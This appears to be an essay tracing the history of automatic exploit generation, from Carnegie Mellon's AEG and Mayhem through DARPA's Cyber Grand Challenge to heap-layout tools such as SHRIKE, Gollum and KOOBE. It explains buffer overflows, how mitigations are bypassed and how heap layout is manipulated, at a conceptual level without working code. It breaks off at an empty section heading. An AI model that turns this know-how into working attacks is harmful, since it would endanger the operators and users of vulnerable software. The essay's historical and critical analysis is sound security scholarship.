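# Automatic exploit generation, from the Carnegie Mellon work of 2011 to language-model agents

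## Exploits and the first automatic generators, 2008–2011

Automatic exploit generation means having a machine turn a flaw in a program into a working attack without human help. People have done this by hand for decades, but it is slow because someone has to understand the flaw, work out what it allows, and build an input that does it. Automating the work would help attackers strike before software makers repair a flaw. It would also help defenders, who have more bugs than they have time to fix, find out which ones are dangerous. The best-known early system, AEG, came from Carnegie Mellon University, and the group's claims about it started a public dispute before they had presented it.

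### Vulnerabilities, crash inputs and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to make it do something it should not. A crash input triggers the flaw and makes the program fail, but gives the attacker no control. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something, such as the ability to run the attacker's own code. Many programming mistakes cannot be exploited. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, in *AEG* (2011), give the example of a line of C that copies 12 bytes into a buffer declared to hold 10. Compilers round the buffer up to 16 bytes, so in practice the copy does no harm.

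The classic harmful bug is the stack buffer overflow. While a function runs, its local variables are stored in a region of memory called the stack, near the return address, which is the location where the program should continue when the function ends. If one of those variables is a buffer for 32 characters and the function copies a user's text into it without checking the length, a long enough text will run past the end of the buffer and overwrite the return address. If the text is junk, the program jumps to a meaningless location and crashes. But if the new return address points to instructions that the attacker has put in memory, perhaps in the same text, the program jumps there and runs them. This is called a control-flow hijack. The attacker's instructions are called shellcode because they typically open a shell, a command prompt with the rights of the attacked program.

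By 2010 operating systems and compilers had several mitigations, defences that make such attacks harder without fixing the flaw. Address randomisation moves the parts of a program around in memory at each run, so the attacker does not know which address to write. Non-executable memory stops the processor from running data as instructions, so shellcode hidden in a text cannot run. A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places in front of the return address. An overflow that reaches the address overwrites the canary first, and the program detects the change and stops. Attackers can get around all of these defences, but doing so takes extra work and often a second flaw.

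### Running a program on unknowns

The early generators use symbolic execution, which means running a program on an unknown instead of a fixed value. For example, a program might read a number x, reject it unless it is greater than 10, double it, and fail if the result is 50. A symbolic run leaves x unknown. At the first test it splits into two copies, one assuming x > 10 and the other x ≤ 10, and the first copy splits again at the second test. The copy that reaches the failure has collected two conditions, x > 10 and 2x = 50. A constraint solver takes such a list and either finds a value that satisfies every condition, here 25, or shows that none exists, in which case no input can take that path.

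This splitting can create too many paths to explore. Each test can double the number of copies, so thirty tests in a row can produce about a billion paths, and a loop that depends on the input adds a path for each possible number of iterations. According to Avgerinos and colleagues, KLEE, a leading symbolic executor of the time, worked in practice only on small programs such as the Unix command that lists files.

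### Two forerunners

A patch reveals something about the flaw it repairs, and security firms and criminals were already comparing patched programs with the old versions by hand. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work. Many patches add a check that rejects bad inputs, so an input that fails the new check will probably trigger the flaw in the old program. Their system compared the two versions, identified the added checks, and used a constraint solver to find an input that would reach a check and fail it. Then it ran the old program on that input under a monitor, or a person looked at what happened.

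It worked on flaws in five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and in the fastest case in under 30 seconds. Windows Update needed about a day to reach 80% of the machines checking for a patch, so Brumley and colleagues concluded that whoever got the patch first could in principle attack most of the other machines before they could download it. They proposed several remedies, including encrypting patches and releasing the key to everyone at once.

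But their "exploit" was any input that made the program break a safety rule. Three of the five results at first only crashed the program, and the group had to repeat the attack many times before memory happened to be laid out in a way that allowed a hijack. Another froze the machine, and the fifth read protected files on a web server. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a post on the security firm's blog, objected that nobody should call this a working exploit. It counted five steps from patch to usable attack and said the automated one was the quickest, taking a practitioner only minutes. Getting from a network packet or a file to the vulnerable function was usually the hard part. The objection is somewhat too strong, given the hijacks and the stolen files, but it identifies a real gap. When the patched code was a library, Brumley and colleagues accepted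 as an exploit a set of arguments to one of its functions, which an attacker would still have to find a way to deliver. Even so, the post estimated that somebody already had a working exploit, written by hand, within 24 hours of most major patches.

The other forerunner was Sean Heelan's master's thesis at Oxford. His program took an input that crashed the target, tracked the user's bytes through memory as the target ran, and built a formula from their path. It then added a description of a successful hijack to the formula, and a solver found bytes that satisfied the result. Heelan (2009) wrote in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia* that the program was about 7,000 lines of C++ and handled three kinds of buffer overflow, and that his tests included a flaw in a large server application.

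Heelan was already doubtful about how far the method could go. Exploit generators had borrowed their technique from tools that generate test inputs, which derive each new input entirely from the path the program has just taken. That path is not enough for many flaws in the heap, the memory a program allocates and releases while running, because the attacker must first arrange the heap, and the path to the crash contains no information about how to do so. Heelan thought better test generation would probably never solve this, since testers have no reason to care about it. In the thesis itself, he called a completely automated and general tool unrealistic and preferred a hybrid of machine analysis and human judgement, in a passage quoted in 2010 by Marius, a contributor to a later mailing-list discussion.

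### How AEG works

Heelan needed a crash input to begin with. AEG, built by Thanassis Avgerinos, Sang Kil Cha, Brent Lim Tze Hao and David Brumley, began with a program's source code and looked for the flaw as well. Its central idea fits on one line. An exploit is an input ε for which

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

Π_bug, the bug condition, is everything that must hold of the input for the program to reach the flaw and break a safety rule, for instance by writing past the end of a buffer. Π_exploit, the exploit condition, describes the state the attacker wants, with the shellcode intact in memory and the return address pointing at it. An input that meets both conditions is an exploit by construction, while one that meets only the bug condition may do no more than crash the program. The group used the techniques of program verification, which normally tries to prove that software is safe,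 to prove that programs were exploitable.

AEG reduces the billion paths by adding a precondition, Π_prec, and dropping any path that cannot satisfy it. For example, when a loop copies a text of up to 42 characters into a buffer for 20, ordinary symbolic execution follows 42 separate paths, one for each possible length, even though the short texts cannot overflow the buffer. Fixing the length at the maximum leaves one path. This rules out hardly any inputs (about 0.4% for each byte of text), but it removes the branching from every copying loop, which is where buffer overflows occur. AEG estimates a suitable length itself by finding the largest fixed-size buffer in the source and adding at least 10%.

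A precondition can also fix the beginning of the input, such as the opening bytes of an image file, or the whole input. If it fixes the whole input, AEG follows a single path, much as Heelan's program did. If every exploit satisfies the precondition, the search misses none. Tighter preconditions make the search faster but can cause it to miss some exploits. For example, a search limited to images with correct headers will not find a flaw that only a malformed header triggers. Among the remaining paths, AEG gives priority to those that already contain a harmless mistake, on the theory that a programmer who has made one mistake will make another.

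Avgerinos and colleagues illustrate the process with iwconfig, a Linux utility for wireless network settings. It has about 3,400 lines of C and runs with full administrator rights.

1. **Find.** AEG runs the program with unknown arguments and follows it to a line that copies the first argument into a buffer without checking its length. The solver returns an argument of more than 32 bytes, enough to overrun the buffer.
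2. **Measure memory.** AEG runs the compiled program on that input, stops it in the vulnerable function, and records where the buffer begins, where the return address is, and what lies between. The source code cannot supply these facts, because the compiler decides the layout.
3. **Solve.** AEG writes the exploit condition using the measured addresses, joins it to the conditions from the first step, and hands the lot to the solver.
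4. **Verify.** AEG runs iwconfig on the answer and checks that an administrator's shell has opened.

All this took about a second, though the figures in the paper vary between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. When the solver found no solution, AEG tried another of its roughly 20 pieces of shellcode or another place to put it. If that failed too, it looked for the next flaw.

A complication in the third step later caused an argument. The overflow overwrites everything between the buffer and the return address, and the program may still need some of that data before the function ends. If the program reads an overwritten value, it crashes before the hijack can happen. AEG handles this with stack restoration, writing back the values that it recorded in the second step.

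### Results and stated scope

The group reported 16 working exploits in 14 open-source projects, at an average of 114.6 seconds each. The average is a little misleading, since xmail, a mail program, took 21 minutes and half of the exploits took less than 16 seconds. Ten exploits needed no hints from the user; four of these needed no precondition, and six relied on the input length that AEG worked out itself. Five more needed the user to supply part of the input's form (for xmail, that it contained an "@" sign), and the last, against a small web server, needed a complete request from the user. KLEE on its own found only one of the bugs, in iwconfig.

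Two of the 16 exploits used zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported before, in the scripting tool expect and the download tool htget. Both worked through environment variables, settings that a user already on the machine passes to a program, and Avgerinos and colleagues conceded that most such attacks are "not terribly exciting". Only two of the 16 exploits worked over a network. The group picked the programs from published lists of vulnerable software, most of the flaws dated from 2001 to 2007, and the results table lists only successes. The test therefore shows that the whole process can run without a person, which nobody had shown before on real programs, but not how often AEG would succeed on a program picked at random.

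The paper's introduction made a broader claim, that practical AEG "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers". The group declared unfounded the belief that untrained attackers would find it hard to discover new flaws and exploit them. The introduction also put address randomisation and non-executable memory outside the goals of the work and said that AEG always required source code. The Carnegie Mellon group's next system, Mayhem, dropped that requirement in 2012. AEG's exploits covered stack overflows and format-string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as formatting instructions. The group said that covering heap overflows would be "a straight-forward extension".

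### The dispute of December 2010

The paper was circulating online two months before the conference. Heelan, by then at the security company Immunity, replied in December with a blog post, *Misleading the Public for Fun and Profit*. He wrote that the paper assumed automatic generation already worked "on bugs that people actually care about", when it did not. He had built such a system himself and estimated that it needed at least two more years of development to be useful against modern software, and even then only as an aid to a skilled person. He considered the flaws AEG exploited easy. He had watched students who had never seen a debugger write exploits of the same quality after a couple of days in Immunity's most basic class, and he doubted that installing and running AEG took any less training.

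He also thought that calling the heap a straightforward extension showed ignorance of heap exploits, which for the past six years or so had required finding ways to make the program rearrange its own heap. Stack restoration made little sense to him when heap addresses changed from run to run, because a pointer recorded in one run would probably lead to the wrong place in the next. He did allow that the paper might be a step in the right direction.

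On 10 December a message signed only "dave" took the argument to Dailydave, a mailing list that exploit writers read, under the title *Automatic Exploitation Paper Peer Review*. Its writer thought the work was interesting enough for a hacker conference but nowhere near revolutionary, and pointed to earlier tools that also automated easy cases. He mistakenly placed a zero-day in iwconfig that was in htget. Charles Miller replied the same day, listing what AEG could not handle: heap overflows, stack canaries, programs without source code, address randomisation and non-executable memory. He found it hard to see any practical impact with those restrictions. Dailydave's thread index lists about two dozen messages that followed within a week.

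Carnegie Mellon posted a reply on its website. On 15 December, Dave Aitel quoted its main point, that there was "no legitimate complaint about the research itself" because Heelan's post was mostly about the introduction. Aitel then raised objections to the research. He took an example like the paper's, changed one line so that a pointer led to newly allocated heap memory, and argued that restoring the pointer's old value would no longer work. He added that a stock of 20 shellcodes would not help with programs that transform their input before storing it. The next day, Heelan wrote that he had emailed the group his technical objections. He said the group had asked for a phone call, but he had declined because he wanted the discussion in writing, and had heard nothing more.

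The objections about changing addresses do not undermine the 16 exploits, which the Carnegie Mellon group produced and checked on the kind of system it had described, with randomisation declared out of scope. But they do seriously weaken the claim about attackers, because those attackers would face computers with randomisation switched on. The remark about the heap was one sentence about future work with no experiment to support it, and Heelan had explained the year before why it was likely to be wrong.

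On 12 December, Julien Vanegue gave the list's best defence of the paper, calling it "high quality formal research for a security problem". He suspected that the industry's best exploit writers would have been as clumsy at the formal part as the academics were at exploitation. He agreed that the claims were overdone, but attributed this to a lack of education in exploitation, not an intent to fool anyone. Marius, writing the day before, thought it arrogant to fault academics for lacking skills that few people in the industry had either, and noted that Carnegie Mellon had written on its own project page that there was "plenty still to do". William Arbaugh saw two communities with different incentives, with academics rewarded for papers and grants and industry for working products. He thought the best work lay in between, where it is hard to make a career. Jon Solworth, a computer scientist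 at the University of Illinois at Chicago, was less hopeful about partial solutions, which he thought had rarely grown into useful ones in security.

Heelan said he had no quarrel with academia as such, but wanted researchers to be able to do by hand the task they proposed to automate. Years later, in *PhD Thesis*, he wrote that his own early work and everyone else's had made the same basic mistake of assuming that a crash input can become an exploit in a single step. An exploit writer usually discards most of that input and uses the flaw as one component of something larger. In 2012 Heelan and Vanegue, who had been on opposite sides of the thread, wrote a paper on constraint solvers with Rolf Rolles. They argued that a solver can use only the information in its formula, so more computing power cannot make up for a formula that omits how a user's input shapes the layout of memory.

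## Mayhem and the Cyber Grand Challenge, 2012–2016

A few months before that paper, in May 2012, the Carnegie Mellon group presented AEG's successor, Mayhem. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues explained in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* that Mayhem needed only the compiled program, which was useful because makers of commercial software seldom release source code. Mayhem kept AEG's basic formula, but compiled code is harder to reason about, because the compiler discards the variables, types and buffers and produces a much longer list of small instructions. Mayhem took on average 3.4 times as long as AEG on a set of programs that AEG had already exploited.

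### How Mayhem searched compiled programs

Most of the instructions a program runs do not depend on user input. A web server, for instance, runs millions of instructions to set itself up before anyone can connect. Mayhem ran such code at normal speed while tracking which data came from the user, and switched to symbolic execution only for instructions that used that data. In 24 Linux programs, more than 95% of the instructions did not use it, and not executing them symbolically made the analysis about eight times faster.

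Mayhem mixed two styles of symbolic execution. An offline executor follows one path at a time. It needs little memory but has to restart the program to try another path. An online executor copies itself at every branch and keeps all the copies in memory, so it never repeats work but eventually runs out of memory. When Cha and colleagues explored every path of a small Unix command with six unknown bytes of input, the online style took about 25 seconds and the offline style 1,400.

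Mayhem started in online mode. When memory ran short, it set some copies aside, keeping little more than the conditions each had collected (about 30 kilobytes). To revive a copy, it picked an input that met those conditions and ran the program on it at normal speed to the point where the copy had stopped.

The other addition concerned memory addresses that depend on the input. Many programs convert text to lower case by looking up each character in a table. The address they read is the start of the table plus the character's code, so if the character is unknown, the address is too. A symbolic executor can pick one possible address, but then it misses every input that leads to a different one. It can also treat the whole of memory as unknown, but this produces formulas too large to solve quickly. Mayhem's first version picked one address, so it could not handle about 40% of the group's examples.

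The later version still fixed the address to a single value whenever the program wrote to memory. For reads, it used the solver to find the lowest and highest addresses the input could reach and, if the range was small enough, put only that range into the formula. It also looked for patterns in the memory contents, because a solver handles a few rules much faster than a separate case for each entry. The lower-case table, for example, has 256 entries but only three rules: characters before the capitals stay the same, capitals go up by 32, and later characters stay the same.

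Mayhem produced working exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and 7 on Windows. The fastest took under two seconds and the slowest almost four hours. Two used previously undocumented flaws, in the Linux programs FreeRadius and Gnugol, and both worked through environment variables, like AEG's zero-days. As with AEG, the group had downloaded programs it knew to be vulnerable, so the count is not a success rate. For ten of the 29, including six of the seven Windows programs, the group also gave Mayhem an input that already crashed the target. When it shortened such inputs for six programs, removing a single character often kept Mayhem from finding the flaw within the time limit.

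The flaws were still stack overflows (25) and format strings (4). Mayhem did not try to bypass randomised addresses or non-executable memory. Cha and colleagues noted that Q, another of the group's systems, could often modify an exploit to do so, but they did not connect the two systems. Mayhem also could not handle programs whose threads interact. The group now listed heap overflows as future work and called it an open question whether its techniques would scale to them in larger programs, which was much more cautious than its 2011 phrase, "straight-forward extension".

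### What the group expected in 2014

The group's survey for a general computing audience, *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014), includes a smaller experiment that is in some ways more informative than the 29 exploits. The group fuzzed all 1,168 programs in one directory of Debian Linux, running them on generated inputs and watching for crashes. A crude script found 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs in 13 minutes. The group checked the bugs by hand and found that five allowed a control-flow hijack. Mayhem exploited four of those, each in 28 seconds or less. It failed on the fifth because a single condition, which turned out to be superfluous, overwhelmed the solver. With that condition removed, Mayhem exploited the bug in less than five seconds.

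Four out of five is a meaningful success rate, but the sample was tiny and the bugs were easy. The group's running example was a program that attackers would have little reason to target. The group also reported zero-day exploits in more exposed software, including media and network applications, but none in anything like Internet Explorer.

The group wrote in its survey that the problem was "far from being solved". In early 2013 the tools could find buffer overflows in programs the size of common Linux utilities. They struggled with flaws that were deep inside a large program or could be reached only after a long exchange of messages, and solvers often could not handle complex functions such as hashes. Heap overflows and use-after-free flaws, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released, remained largely unsolved. The group cited the paper by Vanegue, Heelan and Rolles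 and agreed that they had identified significant obstacles, but said it was more optimistic than they were because of the pace of progress. Eight years earlier, such techniques had been limited to analysing a single function call.

Brumley, Avgerinos and Alexandre Rebert founded a company, ForAllSecure, to develop Mayhem. In 2014 the company ran its symbolic executor on more than 38,000 programs.

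### The Cyber Grand Challenge as an experiment

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had announced a contest for such systems in 2013. It was a version of capture the flag, a game in which teams of hackers attack each other's software while defending their own. Each entrant built a machine that had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove them against its rivals and repair its own copies without human help. More than a hundred teams signed up, and seven reached the final after a qualifying round in June 2015.

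The organisers wrote the programs for the contest, about 250 in all. According to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), each had at least one vulnerability and came with a reference exploit. One program listed in Lunge Technology's *Challenge Information*, part of the official archive, is a text adventure in which the player helps a character called Bob to escape. Its planted flaws include a stack overflow.

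The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. Programs use system calls to get services from the operating system. Linux has hundreds of these calls, while DECREE had seven: stop, send, receive, wait for data, allocate memory, free memory, and generate random numbers. It had no files. *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), by LegitBS, the group that ran the human tournament the same week, adds that a program given the same starting conditions and input would access the same memory addresses every time, which address randomisation is designed to prevent on ordinary computers.

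Machines had only to submit proofs of vulnerability, not carry out full attacks. There were two kinds of proof. One showed control over the processor's registers, small stores that hold data such as the address of the next instruction. The other disclosed data from a protected part of memory. The organisers ran the proofs and handled all the patches, and every machine could download its rivals' patched programs.

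In each round a machine earned points for every program in play:

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the machine's copy in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the machine's own proofs succeeded against more opponents. A perfect score was therefore 400 points. But a machine that did nothing scored 200 when nobody had an exploit for the program, and 100 when somebody did. A machine that installed a patch lost a full round's points for that program. According to *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017), the scoring favoured patching over the number of flaws a machine could exploit.

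### The competing machines

The Mayhem that entered the challenge was much larger than the 2012 version. A ForAllSecure engineer wrote in *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* that the team spent thousands of hours over two years extending it, mostly working on the symbolic executor. Mayhem now also used fuzzing. The team Shellphish explained in Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) how the two methods complement each other. A fuzzer can handle fairly large programs but gets stuck at a check that random changes will almost never satisfy, such as a password. A symbolic executor can solve for the password but struggles with large programs. In Shellphish's machine, the fuzzer explored until it got stuck, the symbolic executor worked out an input that passed the check, and the fuzzer continued from there. All seven finalists used the same fuzzer, AFL.

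*DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (Musca, 2016) summarises Mayhem's two ways of repairing a program. Hot patching inserts a jump just before the suspicious code, which leads to new code that prevents a crash. Recompilation rebuilds the program while preserving the order in which its parts run. Mayhem also had to assess whether a repair was worth making, since a patch could hurt performance or break something that had worked (Brumley, 2018). In the final, it patched only 10 programs.

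### The final of 4 August 2016

The final took place in Las Vegas in front of about 5,000 people and lasted a little over nine hours. The archive in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records 96 rounds. Some accounts say 95, probably because the numbering starts at 0. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Shellphish published the following results in Phrack:

| Machine (team) | Points | Programs it exploited | Programs on which rivals exploited it |
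|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

The organisers fielded 82 challenges, most of them single programs, and the seven machines together exploited 20. That count comes from a summary by Chris Eagle, quoted in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) on the Dailydave list. In at least five of the 20, the machines found flaws that the programs' authors had not intended. Most of the flaws were stack overflows. Eagle thought only one proof had legitimately exploited heap corruption, though he added that the programs used custom heap code that no competitor had seen.

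The machines failed to exploit 62 challenges, although the organisers had a working exploit for each. Time was short, since a challenge could be withdrawn after ten rounds, or about an hour. Ordinary software bugs also caused some of the failures. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because a stray line of code had disabled its handling of challenges made up of several programs.

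Mayhem had a worse fault. According to *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), it took too long to receive data and so did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. It captured its last flag in round 49 but still won. fuzyll, a security blogger who went through the official score files, calculated that a machine that never did anything would have scored 258,500 and come third. Shellphish calculated 255,678, also third. Both figures may be slightly too high, because some exploits that failed against patched programs would have worked against the idle machine's unpatched ones.

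Mayhem's scores in the second half of the contest also support this. From round 50 to the end, fuzyll's round-by-round table adds up to 125,028 points for Mayhem and 125,300 for an idle machine. Xandra, which kept playing, gained only about 1,500 points on Mayhem in that time. Mayhem had earned its entire winning margin in the first 50 rounds, when it exploited 10 programs.

Shellphish had patched nearly everything, expecting rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs. It estimated that it would have won with 271,506 points by patching only after its own attacks, and come second with no patches. The ranking below Mayhem was also sensitive to noise. Availability scores differed between teams by up to 1.6 percentage points before anyone could have installed a patch, enough to change several places.

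### Against people at DEF CON

The next day Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, the hacker convention, as the first machine to play there. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, said that any finish "save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016), though he thought automation might have an advantage in the first few minutes.

LegitBS, the organiser, had adapted the human tournament for the machine by having all teams work on DECREE programs and submit patches and proofs to a central scoring system, instead of defending their own servers as before. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, behind the 14th team's 73,368 and the winner's 113,555. LegitBS said that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams "many times" during the game. It later discovered that it had not re-run proofs in later rounds, although it had told some teams it would,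 and corrected the scores before publishing them.

Mayhem kept up with some of the world's best human teams for parts of the contest, which no machine had done before. Its score was 63% of the winner's, but it is hard to say how close the contest was, because teams earned points even for programs that nobody attacked. The contest also ran on an operating system that DARPA had designed for automatic analysis, which favored the machine.

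### What people said the win meant

In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker said the contest had given "clear proof of principle" that fast, scalable machine defence was possible. He compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which also did not go very far. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-spinoff ForAllSecure wins $2 million top prize* (2016), Brumley said ForAllSecure wanted to check the world's software for exploitable bugs before attackers could use them, and believed its technology could make the world's computers safe.

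The organisers had included versions of two famous flaws, Heartbleed, which had exposed about half a million web servers, and the one behind the SQL Slammer worm of 2003. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported that six of the seven machines patched each flaw within minutes. One of the event's commentators called this "a huge deal", since people had needed days or weeks to patch the originals. Six machines also proved the Slammer flaw, but only one proved Heartbleed.

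Walker's claim holds if "proof of principle" means that a machine can go from an unfamiliar program to a working exploit and a patch without human help. Seven machines did this in public, on programs they had never seen. The evidence for defence that would be useful in practice is much weaker. Five of the seven machines scored less than fuzyll's idle one, often because their own patches lost them more points than their rivals' attacks would have. fuzyll thought an idle machine could do well only because the others found so few flaws, and attributed this to the difficulty of the problem and the incompleteness of the systems rather than to the rules.

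The contest could not show how well its results would carry over to real software. Shellphish, which had good reason to promote the achievement, wrote in Phrack that many of its members thought DECREE was the biggest factor in making the contest possible with the technology of the day. A browser or an office program has files, interacting threads, a complicated heap and randomised addresses, and the Mayhem papers had already named several of these as obstacles. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on an entry to DARPA's next such contest, described the 2016 event as a proof of concept on a "contrived computer architecture".

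The forecasts of 2016 were mostly cautious about dates. Walker said automation "may someday" overcome the attacker's advantage. LegitBS admitted that the whole thing felt "extremely academic" but was confident that hacking tournaments would use the technology from then on. fuzyll expected idle machines to do worse in any future contest as the others improved, but thought the systems were still far from taking anyone's job or making the world safer.

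## Why progress slowed, 2016–2025

After the Cyber Grand Challenge, finding software flaws became much easier, but there was little progress in turning them into exploits for well-defended software. Google's fuzzer Syzkaller, which tests the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), found more than 3,700 bugs in three years, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey by Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues of attempts to automate attacks on kernels. The survey describes finding kernel bugs as cheap and fast, and turning them into exploits as expensive work for skilled people. Of the projects it reviewed, 20 automated the search for flaws. Only four automated the final step of producing a finished exploit, and none of those four began by finding its own flaw. The real gap was probably wider, since the survey did not try to include every paper on finding bugs.

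Sean Heelan saw the same thing when he returned to Oxford for a doctorate in 2016, after seven years of other work. Almost every exploit generator he could find still dealt with stack overflows. He found nobody working on browsers, kernels, or bypassing address randomisation.

### What the formula leaves out

The systems of 2011 to 2016 relied on symbolic execution, where n independent branches give 2ⁿ paths, so doubling a computer's speed lets it explore only one more branch in the same time. AEG's preconditions and Mayhem's shortcuts removed many paths, but those programs were fairly small. The interpreter for PHP, a language common on websites, has about 1.1 million lines of code. Its input is also a program, so the characters an attacker types affect the bytes in memory only very indirectly.

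Heelan saw a worse problem in trying to get from crash input to exploit in one step, as the machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge still did. This can work for a simple stack overflow, because the path to the crash largely determines what lies next to the buffer, but on the heap that depends on every earlier allocation and release of memory.

*Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (Heelan, Melham and Kroening, 2018) gives the example of a program that stores user accounts. Each account has a record containing a pointer to the function that displays it, and a separate buffer for the user's name. Changing a name to a longer one overflows the buffer. This helps an attacker only if an account's record comes directly after the buffer in memory, and the program has no command for arranging that. But the attacker can create four users with names of chosen lengths, delete two to leave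 holes in memory, and create two more whose records and name buffers go into the holes in the right order. The path that triggers the overflow need not include these steps, so a solver working from that path cannot find them.

Mitigations that change addresses at every run cause a different difficulty, because AEG's exploit condition, which described success in advance, no longer works. The attacker first needs a primitive, a limited ability gained from a flaw, such as reading a chosen piece of memory. They use it to learn an address, and only then can they work out the rest of the attack.

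One old PHP flaw, for instance, let an attacker write a single zero byte past the end of a buffer. Heelan and his colleagues used that byte to damage a pointer inside an image, so that reading or changing the image's pixels read or changed other memory instead. This gave them the addresses they needed and a way to hijack the interpreter. Such an exploit seems hard to specify in advance as a single condition on the input, because the goal at each stage depended on what the previous stage had made possible. Heelan came to think of exploits as small programs with several phases, and of generating them as a kind of programming.

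Real systems are also much harder to model than DARPA's contest machine, with its seven system calls and repeatable memory. The code that manages a heap often runs to thousands or tens of thousands of lines and differs between systems. Windows also adds randomness to its heap, and a remote attacker usually does not know the heap's initial state. Kernel exploits need a series of system calls, each depending on what the earlier ones did. Kurmus and colleagues add that the kernel's internal interfaces change so often that a tool built for one version may not work on another.

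### Searching for a heap layout

Heelan responded by splitting the job into stages and solving each with something close to fuzzing. Fuzzing copes with large programs, but it works best with a score that shows whether an input is getting closer to the goal. There is no obvious way to score progress towards a whole exploit, but heap layout is easy to score by the distance in memory between the buffer that overflows and the object the attacker wants to overwrite.

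The 2018 system, SHRIKE, searched at random, without using the distance between the two objects as a guide. It broke the test programs that come with PHP into fragments and recorded what memory each fragment requested or released. Then it strung fragments together, ran the result, and checked whether the two objects were side by side. If not, it tried again. Random search can work here because there are many right answers. The pair can be anywhere in memory, and the order in which holes open and fill usually does not matter.

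Heelan and colleagues tested SHRIKE on 30 layout problems, made by pairing three PHP flaws with ten objects worth overwriting. It solved 21, taking about ten minutes and 720,000 attempts on average on an 80-core server. The main obstacle was noise, their term for extra memory requests that accompany the useful ones and may land between the two objects. SHRIKE solved all 15 problems without noise but only 6 of the 15 with it. Eight of the nine failures involved the same flaw, whose buffer took up eight bytes, a size PHP requests very often.

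The Carnegie Mellon group had expected the heap to be easy. Seven years later, Heelan and his colleagues presented what they described as the first automatic method for arranging it, but the method still needed two large assumptions: that the heap behaves the same way every time and that the attacker knows its starting state. Attacks by someone who already has an account on the machine often meet both assumptions, but attacks from outside usually don't.

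SHRIKE also left most of the exploit to a person, who wrote it with marked gaps for the tool to fill. Heelan considered this a strength. He argued that researchers had pursued full automation and so had barely looked at which parts of the work they could already automate.

### Gollum and KOOBE

The next system, *Gollum* (Heelan, Melham and Kroening, 2019), automated much more. It started from a short program that triggers a heap overflow in the PHP or Python interpreter. A person had marked up this program to show where the overflow happens and which data it writes. Gollum copied the trigger into the interpreter's own test programs, at every workable line, because those tests already create and use many kinds of objects, some of which contain pointers worth corrupting.

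To find them, Gollum ran each combination with a special heap manager that could put any chosen object directly after the overflowing buffer. This took about 2.7 million runs per flaw in PHP and 1.25 million in Python. When a run crashed in a promising way, Gollum varied the numbers and text in the program to see which of them controlled the crash, then tried to build an exploit from it. It looked for a real way to produce the layout only if the exploit worked. This order saves a lot of time because most layouts are useless and finding a way to produce one is slow.

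For the layout search, a genetic algorithm replaced SHRIKE's random guessing. It kept the attempts that brought the two objects closest together, altered and recombined them, and repeated the process. It solved an average of 83% of 50 test problems, compared with just over 60% for random search.

Gollum produced a working exploit in all ten cases the group tried, five of which had no public exploit. After a search for primitives that took 6 to 18 hours, it built the first exploit in under an hour each time. But the group chose flaws that suited the method, and one flaw in an image library counts twice, once for each interpreter. They left out another PHP flaw that let an attacker overwrite only every eighth byte. They thought a human expert could exploit it but Gollum could not.

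The user also had to supply a way around address randomisation. The target could not have control-flow integrity, a mitigation that restricts where a program may jump, and its heap had to be as predictable as it was for SHRIKE. Heelan and colleagues acknowledged these limits and said they were "several steps" from fully automatic attacks on something like Chrome on Windows 10. Gollum is still good evidence for Heelan's diagnosis, because it worked on far larger programs than AEG did, with the kind of flaw the solvers could not handle, and without symbolic execution.

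For the Linux kernel, part of the problem was the number of bugs. Google's automated testing led to 1,216 fixes in roughly a year, and developers wanted to know which bugs were dangerous. In *KOOBE*, Chen, Zou and colleagues dealt with flaws that write past the end of a heap object, and noticed that a fuzzer's crash input often shows only part of what a flaw allows. In one case, the kernel seemed to write a fixed, useless number out of bounds, but an extra system call beforehand let the attacker choose the number.

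KOOBE looked for such hidden abilities with fuzzing and symbolic execution. It worked out how far a flaw could write, how many bytes and with what values, then searched for a kernel object that an attacker could usefully corrupt with that write. Chen and colleagues tested KOOBE on 17 flaws, only five of which had public exploits. It found a strategy for 11, and they turned all 11 into working exploits. They treated getting past the kernel's mitigations as a separate problem. Another tool, KEPLER, solved part of that problem, but only for an attacker who had already hijacked control flow. Kurmus and colleagues note that control-flow integrity in the kernel blocks KEPLER's approach.

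By 2020, researchers had automated many of the pieces, but each tool worked only if some of the other pieces were already in place. In a 2019 blog post named after the *Gollum* paper, Heelan guessed that exploit generation driven by fuzzing would dominate within a couple of years, with symbolic execution kept for jobs that needed its precision. He was right about the limits of solvers, but by 2026 he was experimenting with language models.

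### From attacking to repairing

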